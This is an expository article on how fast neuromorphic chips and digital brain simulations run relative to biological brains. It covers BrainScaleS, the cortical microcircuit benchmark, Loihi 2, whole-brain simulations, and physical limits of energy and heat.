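The Heidelberg group made Spikey, its first accelerated chip with spiking neurons, in 2004 and its first BrainScaleS system in 2010 (Schemmel, *Spike-based Analog Computing with BrainScaleS*, 2022). Manufacturers normally saw a silicon wafer into separate chips, but BrainScaleS-1 keeps a 20-centimetre wafer whole and connects its 384 chips directly. By 2016 the group had 20 wafers with a total of four million neurons (Heidelberg University, *Neuromorphic computer coming online*, 2016).

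The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, uses a newer manufacturing process with smaller transistors. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) explains that these made room for a digital processor that controls how the synapses learn.

| | BrainScaleS-1 | BrainScaleS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed-up factor | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Time for one biological second | 0.1 ms | 1 ms |
| Manufacturing process | 180 nm | 65 nm |
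| Neurons | about 200,000 per wafer | 512 per chip |
| Synapses | about 43 million per wafer | 131,072 per chip |

BrainScaleS-2 runs ten times slower than BrainScaleS-1, which ran at 10,000 times biological speed. In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) do not explicitly say why they made it slower, but they describe a problem that the higher speed had made worse. In some experiments, the network controls a simulated body, which has to react to the network's output within a short and predictable time. On BrainScaleS-1, the connection to the simulation was too slow and irregular for this, and at that speed even a short delay corresponds to a long stretch of biological time. BrainScaleS-2 can run the simulated body on the chip itself.

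Spikes also take time to travel between chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured a delay of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. At a speed-up of 1,000, this corresponds to about a millisecond in the brain, similar to the delay at the hippocampal synapse. At 10,000, it would be 9 to 13 milliseconds, about as long as a whole step of the brain's computation. The speed-up depends on adjustable circuit settings, so users can lower it somewhat if the delay causes problems.

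### A year of cortical activity in 53 minutes

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a model of a small patch of cortex on one BrainScaleS-1 wafer. In 53 minutes, the network covered more than a year of biological time, after which its neurons still fired at rates comparable to those in a software simulation.

The wafer was too small for the full model, which has about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The version that ran had 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, with stronger connections to make up for the missing ones. The wafer has far more than 7,712 neuron circuits, but *Constructive community race* (2025) notes that designers have to join several to give each neuron a realistic number of inputs. The synapses also did not learn, so the run tested the hardware's stability but did not simulate a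 year of development.

Short runs gain much less from the speed-up. Loading the network takes about a minute the first time. Changing its inputs or connection strengths and running it for ten biological seconds then takes about ten seconds, even though the run itself lasts only a millisecond. If T is the biological time covered and each run needs ten seconds of preparation, the effective speed-up is

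T / (10 s + T/10,000)

This is about 1 for ten biological seconds, 350 for an hour and 4,600 for a day. Only runs of weeks or more come close to 10,000.

At full speed, the wafer handled 162 billion synaptic events a second, more than eight times as many as the fastest digital system in the comparison by Schmidt and colleagues. They assumed a worst-case power of 2 kilowatts, which gives about 12 nanojoules per event. That is roughly 300,000 times the 40 femtojoules per synapse implied by Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex. The actual figure for the wafer is probably well below 12 nanojoules, since they expect the system to use considerably less than 2 kilowatts.

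### A virtual insect that finds its way home

Bees can return to the nest after a winding search for food because their brains keep track of the nest's direction and distance. In *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues (2019) reproduced this ability with 18 neurons on BrainScaleS-2. Four inputs to the network represented the direction a virtual insect's head was pointing, and two more represented how fast the scene was moving past each eye. The chip's processor simulated the insect's surroundings and exchanged signals with the network every 100 microseconds.

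Each flight lasted 200 milliseconds, or 200 seconds of biological time. The insect wandered at random for the first quarter, then two motor neurons steered it back to its starting point. A hundred flights take 20 seconds and cover 20,000 seconds of biological time. *BrainScaleS greater versatility for neuromorphic emulation*, in ERCIM News, reports a matching 5.5 hours of exploration in 20 seconds.

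The speed made it practical to repeat the experiment many times. Pehle and colleagues describe an artificial evolution of the network that took about 12 hours for 200 generations of 1,000 insects. They estimate that it would have taken 448 days without the speed-up. The flights took about 11 of the 12 hours, so preparing the chip added little time.

The 448 days is how long the network would take at biological speed. A software simulation of 18 neurons could also run much faster than that, so this comparison overstates the chip's advantage over an ordinary computer.

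### Learning to play Pong

Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* with a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to follow a moving ball. They used a prototype of BrainScaleS-2 with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses.

The playing field had 32 columns, each with its own input and its own neuron. In each round, the input for the ball's column sent 20 spikes to all the neurons, and the paddle moved towards the column whose neuron fired most. The network received a reward R of 1 if this was the ball's column and 0.3 less for each column it was off, with no reward beyond three columns. The processor then changed the strength w of each synapse by

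Δw = β (R − R̄) e

Here β sets the learning rate and R̄ is the average recent reward for that ball position. A small circuit in each synapse measured e, which is large when input spikes tend to arrive just before the neuron fires. Synapses that contributed to a better reward than usual therefore became stronger.

After 50,000 rounds, the network aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93% of the columns. Training took 25 seconds on the chip and 40 minutes in NEST, a standard simulator for spiking networks, running on one core of a desktop processor.

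| Per round | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Running the neurons | 0.22 ms | 4.3 ms with added noise, 1.2 ms without |
| Whole round | 0.4 ms | about 50 ms |
| Energy | 23 µJ for the whole round | at least 106 mJ with noise or 29 mJ without, for the neurons only |

The software spent most of each round on the learning rule, in code that the team had not optimised. For the neurons alone, the chip was about 20 times as fast as the simulation with noise and about five times as fast as the simulation without it. But the simulated network needed noise to learn, because otherwise it never tried different moves. On the chip, random fluctuations in the circuits provided this variation without extra computation.

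Each round covered 200 milliseconds of biological activity, so even the noisy software simulation ran the neurons at 47 times biological speed. Wunderlich and colleagues expect the chip's lead to grow with network size, because larger networks slow software down.

The energy advantage is larger. The chip used about 4,600 times less energy than the desktop processor needed for the noisy neurons alone, even though the chip's figure also includes learning and the game. Wunderlich and colleagues did not count the rest of the chip's circuit board, and for the computer they counted only the processor.

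BrainScaleS-2 can also recognise simple images. Pehle and colleagues trained a network with 246 neurons in its middle layer to classify handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels. It classified a digit within 7 microseconds and was right 97.6% of the time. That is about 20,000 times faster than the 150 milliseconds human brains took to distinguish photographs with animals from those without. Reading a small digit is far easier than finding an animal in a photograph, so the ratio does not show that the chip recognises images 20,000 times faster than a person.

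### How spike traffic grows with speed

A faster network has to deliver more spikes each second. With N neurons, an average biological firing rate r and a speed-up factor S, the network produces

N × r × S

spikes per second. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* explains that the factor of 10,000 influenced most of the design decisions in BrainScaleS-1, because the communication between neurons has to speed up by the same amount.

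A BrainScaleS-2 chip whose neurons fire at an average of 10 hertz in biological time produces

512 × 10 × 1,000 ≈ 5 million spikes per second

This is well within the capacity of the links that Ilmberger and Schemmel use between chips, which carry up to 250 million spikes a second. Incoming spikes are more of a problem, because each neuron receives input from many others. At the same firing rate, a chip's 131,072 synapses receive a total of 1.3 billion spikes a second. If every synapse were connected to a different neuron on another chip, the incoming traffic would be five times what the link can carry. The load is lower when one incoming spike serves several synapses.

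Now take a network of a hundred million neurons, somewhat more than a mouse has, with a thousand synapses each. At 10 hertz and a factor of 1,000, it would produce

10⁸ × 10 × 1,000 = 10¹² spikes per second

and each spike would have to reach a thousand synapses, which makes 10¹⁵ deliveries a second. Numbering a hundred million neurons takes 27 bits. Sending each spike's address once would take 27 terabits a second, and sending it separately to every synapse would take a thousand times as much.

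One neuron circuit on BrainScaleS-2 has only 256 synapses, so each neuron would need four circuits. A chip would then hold 128 neurons, so the network would need about 780,000 chips. In the worst case, where every synapse needs its own delivery from another chip, each chip would have to receive 1.28 billion spikes a second. The present links could carry the spikes only if the speed-up factor fell to about 195. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip or using faster links would help.

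The boards that connect the chips would also use a lot of power. In the current design, 24 of them take about 400 watts, or 17 watts per chip. At that rate, the boards for 780,000 chips would need 13 megawatts.

Congestion causes errors in an analogue network because the neurons keep running and late spikes reach them at the wrong moment. A digital simulation can instead wait for late messages before it calculates the next step. On BrainScaleS-2, the connections inside the chip can store few waiting spikes and lose some if congestion continues.

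Spike traffic already limits what experimenters can observe. On BrainScaleS-1, Schmidt and colleagues recorded spikes from only 30 neurons when the network's average firing rate exceeded 30 hertz in biological time, because the links to the outside could not carry all the spikes.

### Neurons that differ from one another

Because analogue circuits vary from one copy to the next, some neurons on an uncalibrated chip run faster than others. Engineers have to measure and adjust each neuron separately. In the Pong prototype, this calibration brought the time constants to within 5% of their targets. The full chip has 24 adjustable analogue settings per neuron, more than 12,000 in all. Each chip's own processors can calibrate it, so calibration need not take longer as chips are added.

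Learning can compensate for some of the differences between neurons. Without calibrated time constants, the Pong network still learned to catch the ball in 80% of the columns. To test how much a trained network depends on its particular neurons, Wunderlich and colleagues randomly reassigned the neurons to different columns and kept the learned connection strengths. The share of columns in which the network could catch the ball fell from 85% to 47%, then recovered to 81% after another 50,000 rounds of training. Copying a trained analogue network to another chip would therefore probably require careful calibration or further training, whereas a digital network can be copied exactly.

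A whole wafer inevitably contains some faulty components. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes how the designers of BrainScaleS-1 made the system tolerate them.

### Slow bodies and real-time chips

At a speed-up factor of 1,000, one second in the outside world corresponds to almost 17 minutes of activity in the network. A video camera that takes 30 pictures a second would give the network a new image only every 33 seconds of network time. The virtual insect avoids this problem because its surroundings run as fast as its brain.

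Pehle and colleagues tried to give the network a physical body fast enough to keep up with it. Two arms moved a light sensor over a lit screen, and a small network steered it towards the brightest point. Motors of the kind that position hard-drive heads can respond to pulses of about 10 microseconds, but the system's quickest back-and-forth corrections took about 10 milliseconds each, or 10 seconds of biological time. Pehle and colleagues see more promise in tasks that are already fast, such as steering laser beams or processing radar signals.

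Other designers, like Mead, deliberately make analogue neurons run at biological speed. Neurogrid, a system of analogue chips from Stanford University with about a million neurons, runs in real time. With a one-picofarad capacitor, a time constant of 10 milliseconds requires a conductance of only 100 picosiemens, or a resistance of 10 billion ohms. Many designers achieve this low conductance with the small currents of Mead's method, whereas BrainScaleS runs its transistors above the voltage at which they switch on, where larger currents flow. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) distinguishes the first BrainScaleS system from real-time devices by its much shorter time constants.

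A real-time chip produces a thousandth as much spike traffic as an equally large network on BrainScaleS-2, and ordinary sensors can keep up with it. But the chip would take a year to run the experiment that BrainScaleS-1 finished in 53 minutes.

### The systems in 2025 and 2026

The Heidelberg group is now connecting BrainScaleS-2 chips into larger systems. Ilmberger and Schemmel took their measurements on a prototype with four chips. A complete case will contain 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. The group has installed the first systems in Heidelberg and plans to link at least 120 chips in one rack, which would provide more than 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. Ilmberger and Schemmel expect this to add about 0.4 microseconds to the delay between chips.

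The rack would still have less than a third as many neurons as a single BrainScaleS-1 wafer. Its size is partly due to reused boards from the older system, which use more than ten times as much power as the neuromorphic chips. The group is developing direct connections between chips, which should save space and power. Pehle and colleagues proposed a wafer-scale version of BrainScaleS-2 in 2022, but said it would need further work and funding.

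Researchers still use both generations. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* examines how spikes travel on and off the older wafers. The speed-up on BrainScaleS-2 is adjustable, but experimenters still choose a factor of 1,000, as in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026).

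## Digital simulations timed against the brain

A digital machine, unlike the analogue circuits of BrainScaleS, has to calculate what its neurons would do, so its speed depends on how many neurons it simulates, how often they fire and how many connections they have. The fastest digital simulation of a small patch of cortex runs about 23 times as fast as living tissue, but simulations on the scale of whole brains have tended to run slower than real time.

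### How a computer steps a network through time

The computer divides biological time into short steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and works out the state of the whole network at the end of each one. If the input current I stays constant during a step of length Δt, the voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at the end of the step follows exactly from its voltage at the start:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) e^(−Δt/τ) + R I (1 − e^(−Δt/τ))

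The exponentials are the same at every step, so the computer calculates them once. Each update then takes only a few multiplications and additions. If the new voltage is above the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the neuron.

Getting the spikes to other neurons takes much more work. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) divide each step into four phases. First, every processor core updates its own neurons and records which fired. The cores then pack the identities of those neurons into messages, which they exchange in the third phase. Finally, each core looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds the strength of each synapse to the receiving neuron's list of future inputs, in the slot for the step at which the spike should arrive.

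If a spike can arrive as soon as one step after it was sent, no core can start the next step until it has all the spikes from the last one. The steps have to follow one another, 10,000 of them for each biological second, and the speed-up factor is

speed-up factor = Δt / t_step

where t_step is the physical time the machine takes per step. Real time allows 100 microseconds for a step of 0.1 milliseconds, and a factor of 100 allows one microsecond. Extra processors can shorten a step, but they can't reduce the number of steps.

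### A square millimetre of cortex as the common test

Many teams time their machines on the same network, a model of the "cortical microcircuit" that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, using data from rats and cats, and has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers. Each neuron has 3,880 synapses on average, which makes about 300 million in all. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* describes this as the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. Larger networks have more neurons but not many more synapses per neuron, so they are less densely connected.

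A simulation passes the test if its neurons' firing rates, spike irregularity and correlations match reference data. The network doesn't recognise or learn anything, so the benchmark measures how fast a machine can run a piece of cortex-like circuitry (speed at the network level), not how fast it could think.

When the model appeared, simulating one second of biological time took several minutes. The table shows the progress since 2018. The figures up to 2023 come from *Constructive community race* and the later ones from Schöfmann and colleagues.

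| Year | Machine | Speed-up factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Computer cluster, 12 nodes | 0.41 | 9,941 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 graphics processor | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 601 |
| 2021 | One Nvidia Titan RTX graphics processor | 1.4 | Not reported |
| 2022 | Two server nodes | 1.9 | 480 |
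| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 4.0 | 284 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 | 48 |
| 2024 | One Agilex 7 FPGA | 1.3 | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 13, chips only |

SpiNNaker is a University of Manchester machine with many small, low-power processors. FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose logic engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Graphcore's IPU is an AI chip with memory next to each of its 1,472 cores.

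In these results, faster simulations usually used less energy, whereas raising a chip's voltage and clock rate makes it faster but increases its energy use. A machine draws power even while it waits for data, so finishing in half the time at the same power uses half the energy.

The energy figures are not strictly comparable. *neuroAIx-Framework* reports 929 watts for the 35 FPGA boards, more than half of it used by memory and other parts rather than the FPGAs themselves. The IPU figure covers only the chips. By the published numbers, neuroAIx uses 3.6 times as much energy per event as the IPUs, but counting only the FPGAs would bring the ratio below two. Estimates differ even for the same run. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* gives 5,900 nanojoules for the SpiNNaker run of 2018, a third more than the figure in the table.

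All the machines use far more energy per synaptic event than the brain, for which *neuroAIx-Framework* quotes an estimate of 19 to 760 femtojoules. The IPUs use between 17,000 and 690,000 times as much. In the fastest runs, they used about 11,400 joules to simulate 15 biological minutes in 40 seconds. They therefore drew almost 290 watts, about as much as 14 human brains, to simulate one square millimetre of cortex.

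### Why a faster clock would not help much

The IPU simulation spends little of each step on arithmetic. At the microcircuit's average firing rate of 3.2 hertz, about 25 neurons fire in each step, and their spikes must reach 96,000 synapses. The four chips have 5,888 cores, each running six threads (separate streams of instructions) in turn, so each thread processes an average of only 2.7 synapses per step.

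At a speed-up of 22.7, a step takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,100 cycles of the IPU's 1.85-gigahertz clock. Each thread gets a sixth of those cycles, enough for roughly 1,350 instructions. Much of that time goes on passing spikes between cores, searching lists and waiting. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest thread has about 18 synapses to process, nearly seven times the average, and the others must wait for it to finish. Delivering spikes takes the largest share of the step and updating the neurons the smallest.

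Using eight IPU chips instead of four made the simulation slower. Each core had half as much work, but messages had further to travel, so the speed-up factor fell to 15.6 at best.

Ordinary processors have a bigger problem with memory. The synapses of a neuron that fires may be anywhere in main memory, so the cores spend most of their time waiting for data. An IPU core can read any part of its own memory in six clock cycles, but it has only 624 kibibytes, so the network has to be small enough to fit.

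SpiNNaker is another good test of how much clock rate matters. Its processors run at only 200 megahertz, less than a tenth of the rate of a typical server. In 2018, each simulation step took 400,000 clock cycles, or 2 milliseconds, which was 20 times longer than real time allows. A year later, *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* reported real-time operation with the same type of chip. The programmers had spread the processing of incoming spikes over more cores, using twice as many boards, and changed the neurons' starting voltages to prevent a burst of spikes in the first step. The machine then ran in real time for 12 hours.

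Other chips with slow clocks have run faster than real time. In *NeuroRing*, Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026) ran the full microcircuit at 1.2 times biological speed on two FPGAs. Their designs for the full model ran at clock rates of about 200 to 270 megahertz. Spikes travelled in both directions around a ring of cores, and each core sorted its outgoing messages so that those for nearby cores left first.

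### How far the microcircuit could speed up

Neuroscientists would like a speed-up of 100 so that they could study learning and development over days or weeks. At that speed, the machine would have to complete all four phases of a step in a microsecond. *Constructive community race* gives the delay of a standard network link between computers as 5 microseconds for an older link and 0.5 for a modern one, so a single message would take at least half of the step.

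Graphics processors have a different delay because they run a simulation as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. The GeNN simulator starts four kernels per step for the microcircuit. This takes at least 10 microseconds, which limits the speed-up to about 10 unless programmers find a way to combine kernels.

*Constructive community race* gives a more optimistic forecast for SpiNNaker and FPGAs. If engineers halve the width of transistors, four times as many fit into the same area, and a program that uses them all could run four times as fast. By this rule, a neuroAIx made with 12.5-nanometre technology instead of 28 would reach a speed-up of 100. However, communication between chips would have to speed up by the same factor, and smaller transistors would not achieve that.

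Simulation speed has improved much more slowly in recent years than it did early on. The IPU record of 2026 is only 11% faster than neuroAIx was in 2023. The IPU system is also easier to adapt, because changing its neuron model takes seconds, whereas an FPGA design may need a new layout of its logic.

For short experiments, setup takes longer than the run. The IPU software needs more than two minutes to build the tables each core uses to send spikes to the right place. Researchers can save and reuse these tables, and simulating a full biological day then takes about an hour. The timings exclude copying spikes to the host computer, and the synapses do not learn. Updating every synapse during the run would require more computation per spike.

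### Simulations of whole brains

A whole brain should not necessarily be slower to simulate than the microcircuit, even though it has far more neurons, because if the machine grows with the network, each core has about the same number of neurons to update. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes larger networks as easier to simulate relative to their size, because they are less densely connected. In practice, the largest simulations give each core far more neurons than the record runs do, or model each neuron in more detail.

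An early program, Compass, simulated the cores of IBM's TrueNorth chip on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it ran 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses 388 times slower than real time. In 2019, the Shoubu supercomputer ran a billion-neuron model of a cat's cerebellum in real time. The cerebellum's regular layers probably helped, since programmers can divide them into tiles and give each processor its own tile.

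The most detailed large simulation is of the whole mouse cortex. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments with their own voltages, so the model can follow how signals spread through a cell's branches. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds.

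That speed required 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, or about one node for every 62 neurons if the model had nine million. Each of the microcircuit's neurons has a single voltage, and one server runs all 77,000 of them faster than real time. The detail therefore takes a lot of computing, but nobody knows how much of that detail a mind would need. It is useful for what the model was built to study, which the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* says includes disease, brain waves and the spread of seizures.

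*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation at the scale of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran in China on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. An earlier Digital Brain model had the same number of neurons but 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. CerebroSim takes the brain's large-scale connections from magnetic resonance scans, which do not show individual synapses, so its detailed wiring is a statistical guess.

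The run achieved 24.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second. LineShine's nodes could in theory perform about 2,200 quadrillion, so the simulation used about 1% of their capacity. Feng and colleagues attribute this low usage to memory and communication. Their spike messages averaged 357 bytes, while a supercomputer's network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Each process also had to send messages to an average of 19,000 others.

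CerebroSim uses the brain's signal delays to reduce some of the overhead of this traffic. A spike in the model takes an average of 76 steps to arrive, so the computer can wait and send it with others in a larger packet. The method is much less useful in a network whose spikes must arrive at the next step.

When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network and the machine together, the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. They also report the simulation's size and arithmetic rate, but none of these figures gives its speed relative to the brain. The high efficiency suggests that communication need not halt a simulation as it grows.

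Memory makes it hard to simulate a whole brain as fast as the microcircuit. Each core in the CerebroSim run handled nearly 7,700 neurons, compared with 13 on the IPUs. Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 700 terabytes, and since an IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes, the synapses alone would take almost 800,000 chips. CerebroSim avoids storing many of its connections by regenerating them from random-number formulas as needed. These connections can't retain anything the network learns unless the computer stores the changes separately.

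### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

In April 2024, Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 digital neuromorphic chips. Intel said it could run its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times as fast as a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times as fast. The announcement described these networks only as bio-inspired spiking models, so the claim is hard to compare with results for the microcircuit.

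A test at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, shows how much the choice of network matters. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) used 12 Loihi 2 chips to simulate a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The diagram has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which the team merged into 15 million connections.

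They first stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. Only 0.3% of the brain's neurons became active, so the average firing rate was about 0.1 hertz. The chips simulated one biological second in 54 milliseconds, a speed-up of 19. The team then made all the neurons fire at random at various rates and timed the simulation again:

| Average firing rate | Speed-up with 0.1 ms steps | Speed-up with 1 ms steps |
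|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz (sugar experiment) | 19 | 81 |
| 0.5 Hz | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 Hz | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 Hz | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 Hz | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 Hz | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 40 Hz | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The chips were faster than a fly only while its neurons were fairly quiet, because delivering spikes slowed them down. In the two columns, steps ten times as long make the quiet network about four times faster, because most of its time goes on the steps. At 40 hertz, the longer steps cut the running time by only 17%, because the chips spend most of their time delivering spikes.

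Intel's factor of 20 is therefore plausible for a network with little activity. It would be much harder to reach with the cortical microcircuit, whose neurons fire at 3.2 hertz and have 3,880 synapses each, compared with about 110 connections per neuron in the fly model. At 40 hertz, the 12 chips delivered about 100 million synaptic events a second, while the four IPUs delivered about 22 billion.

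The fly's wiring was hard to fit on Loihi 2, which may explain part of this difference. Some neurons have more than 10,000 inputs, and the memory beside each core is small. To fit all the connections, Wang and colleagues let several incoming fibres share one memory entry if they had the same effect on a neuron. This saved memory but increased the number of spike messages, and it works only if the synapses' strengths stay fixed. The wiring would have been even harder to fit on the older TrueNorth chip, which allowed only 256 inputs per neuron.

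Sandia's team also compared Loihi 2 with Brian 2, a standard software simulator, and found it up to about 350 times faster. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) describes a simulation of all 302 neurons of a small worm on one chip, with delays 514 to 1,211 times shorter than with NEURON, another software simulator. Both results measure speed relative to software, so the speed relative to biology depends on how fast the software runs. If NEURON took ten seconds to simulate one biological second, a chip 1,000 times faster would have a speed-up factor of 100 over biology.

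SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester machine, is designed to run in real time. Each chip has 152 processors, and *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes a planned full system of 70,000 chips. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that one core simulating 1,024 neurons in 1-millisecond steps can handle up to 12 million synaptic events a second. That is close to the load of 1,024 microcircuit neurons in real time, although the microcircuit needs 0.1-millisecond steps.

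When the chip has time to spare, it slows down to save energy instead of running ahead of real time. In a test that recognised hand gestures from a camera, the cores switched to a faster setting, which uses more power, only in steps with many spikes. They still finished every step within a millisecond and used 28% less energy than if they had stayed at the fast setting.

### A chip "matching speed of human brain"

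In July 2026, Peking University made a much broader claim about speed in its announcement *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). The chip is built from phase-change memristors, a type of device that some artificial neurons use to add up their inputs. Neuroscience News repeated the comparison in its headline, *New Chip Matches Real-Time Human Brain Speed*.

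*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (*Science*, 2026) concerns a type of program that combines a neural network with equations for how something changes over time. The team used it to reconstruct the folded surface of the cortex in three dimensions, a task in medical imaging. The chip processes images of a brain rather than simulating one, and it could process other shapes in the same way.

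The memristors store the network's weights and multiply by them in place, so the chip spends less time moving data. The chip also uses the drift in a memristor's conductance after it has been set, which is normally a nuisance. One iteration of the calculation takes 2.12 milliseconds, about as long as a few spikes, and the comparison with the brain is based on this similarity. But a complete reconstruction takes many iterations, and Electronics For You puts the total at under half a second.

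The useful comparison for this chip is with other machines. It has no speed-up factor because it doesn't simulate a period of biological time, and there is no human time to compare it with because people don't calculate the surface of a cortex from a scan in their heads. The *Science* paper reports that the system was 50 to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, although this result combines measurements on the chip with simulations. The memristor chip's clock runs at 50 megahertz, less than a twentieth of the A100's.

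## Physical theory: energy, heat and distance in a brain-sized machine

The machines timed against the brain so far have used thousands of times as much energy per synaptic event as living tissue. Engineers may well improve on that, so today's speeds are a poor guide to how fast a brain-sized machine could run. Physical theory gives a rougher but more general estimate, based on the energy each operation needs, how the machine can shed heat and how long signals take to cross it.

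### Cannell's calculation

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, estimated in *Brain Efficiency* how much power a sped-up brain would need. Cannell imagines a neuromorphic computer with as many synapses as the brain, each of which stores a connection strength and also computes with it. If N synapses each use an energy E per step and the machine takes f steps a second, its power is

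P = N × E × f

Cannell assumes that the machine matches the brain's energy per operation, so at brain speed it uses about 10 watts, half the usual estimate for a human brain. Cannell takes the brain's step rate to be 1 kilohertz, about the peak rate of its fastest neurons, and divides the power by a surface area of 0.01 square metres to get the power density.

| Speed relative to the brain | Step rate | Power | Power density (W/m²) | Temperature if the heat only radiated away |
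|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kHz | 10 W | 1,000 | 364 K (91 °C) |
| 1,000 | 1 MHz | 10 kW | 1 million | about 2,000 K |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GHz | 10 MW | 1 billion | about 11,500 K |

The temperatures follow from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, P/A = σT⁴, where P is the power that a black surface of area A radiates at temperature T, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. By this law, the fastest machine would be about twice as hot as the surface of the sun.

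A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that brains and chips don't rely on radiation to shed heat. Blood cools the brain, and fans or liquids cool chips. Another commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres would carry away 400 megawatts if it warmed from 0 to 100 °C, which is 40 times the output of the fastest machine in the table.

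A machine a thousand times faster than the brain would produce only slightly more heat per unit of area than chips that data centres already cool. An Nvidia H100 uses 700 watts on a chip of about 1,000 square millimetres, or 700,000 watts per square metre. Cannell's surface area of 0.01 square metres is also small for a brain. A sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the size Cannell gives elsewhere in the essay, has about 13 times as much surface.

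A machine a million times faster would have to be larger than a brain. At a million watts per square metre, a 10-megawatt machine needs 10 square metres of chip surface. If the chips were stacked a centimetre apart, with coolant between them, they would fill a cube 46 centimetres on each side, about a hundred times the volume of a brain.

### What the calculation assumes

Cannell assumes that an operation takes the same energy at any speed, but in ordinary chips a faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. Cannell estimates that circuits running at the voltage neurons use, about 70 millivolts, could still switch at megahertz rates, so the assumption may hold for a thousandfold speed-up. Gigahertz rates need closer to 1 volt. With the same capacitances, that would multiply the energy per operation by about 200, and the fastest machine would use 2 gigawatts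 instead of 10 megawatts.

The calculation also assumes that all power rises with activity. About half of a living brain's energy goes to upkeep, which need not speed up with its signals. Most of the rest maintains resting voltages, and that part would have to grow, because a neuron with a time constant a thousand times shorter leaks a thousand times as much current. If 5 of the 10 watts stayed fixed and the rest scaled, a machine running a thousand times faster would use about 5 kilowatts instead of 10, and this correction can never exceed a factor of two.

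The boldest assumption by far is that the machine is as efficient as a brain. The four Graphcore chips that hold the speed record for simulating the cortical microcircuit use at least 17,000 times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain does. At that efficiency, a machine running a million times faster than a brain would need 170 gigawatts. If it were instead a million times as efficient as the brain, it would need 10 watts. Much of the argument about fast minds and energy therefore depends on how close the brain's efficiency is to the physical limits.

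### The Landauer limit

A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a computer erases it, it has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. They gain it as heat. The least heat per erased bit, known as the Landauer limit, is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and discards them starts with 16 bits and keeps about 8, so it has to give off at least eight times this amount.

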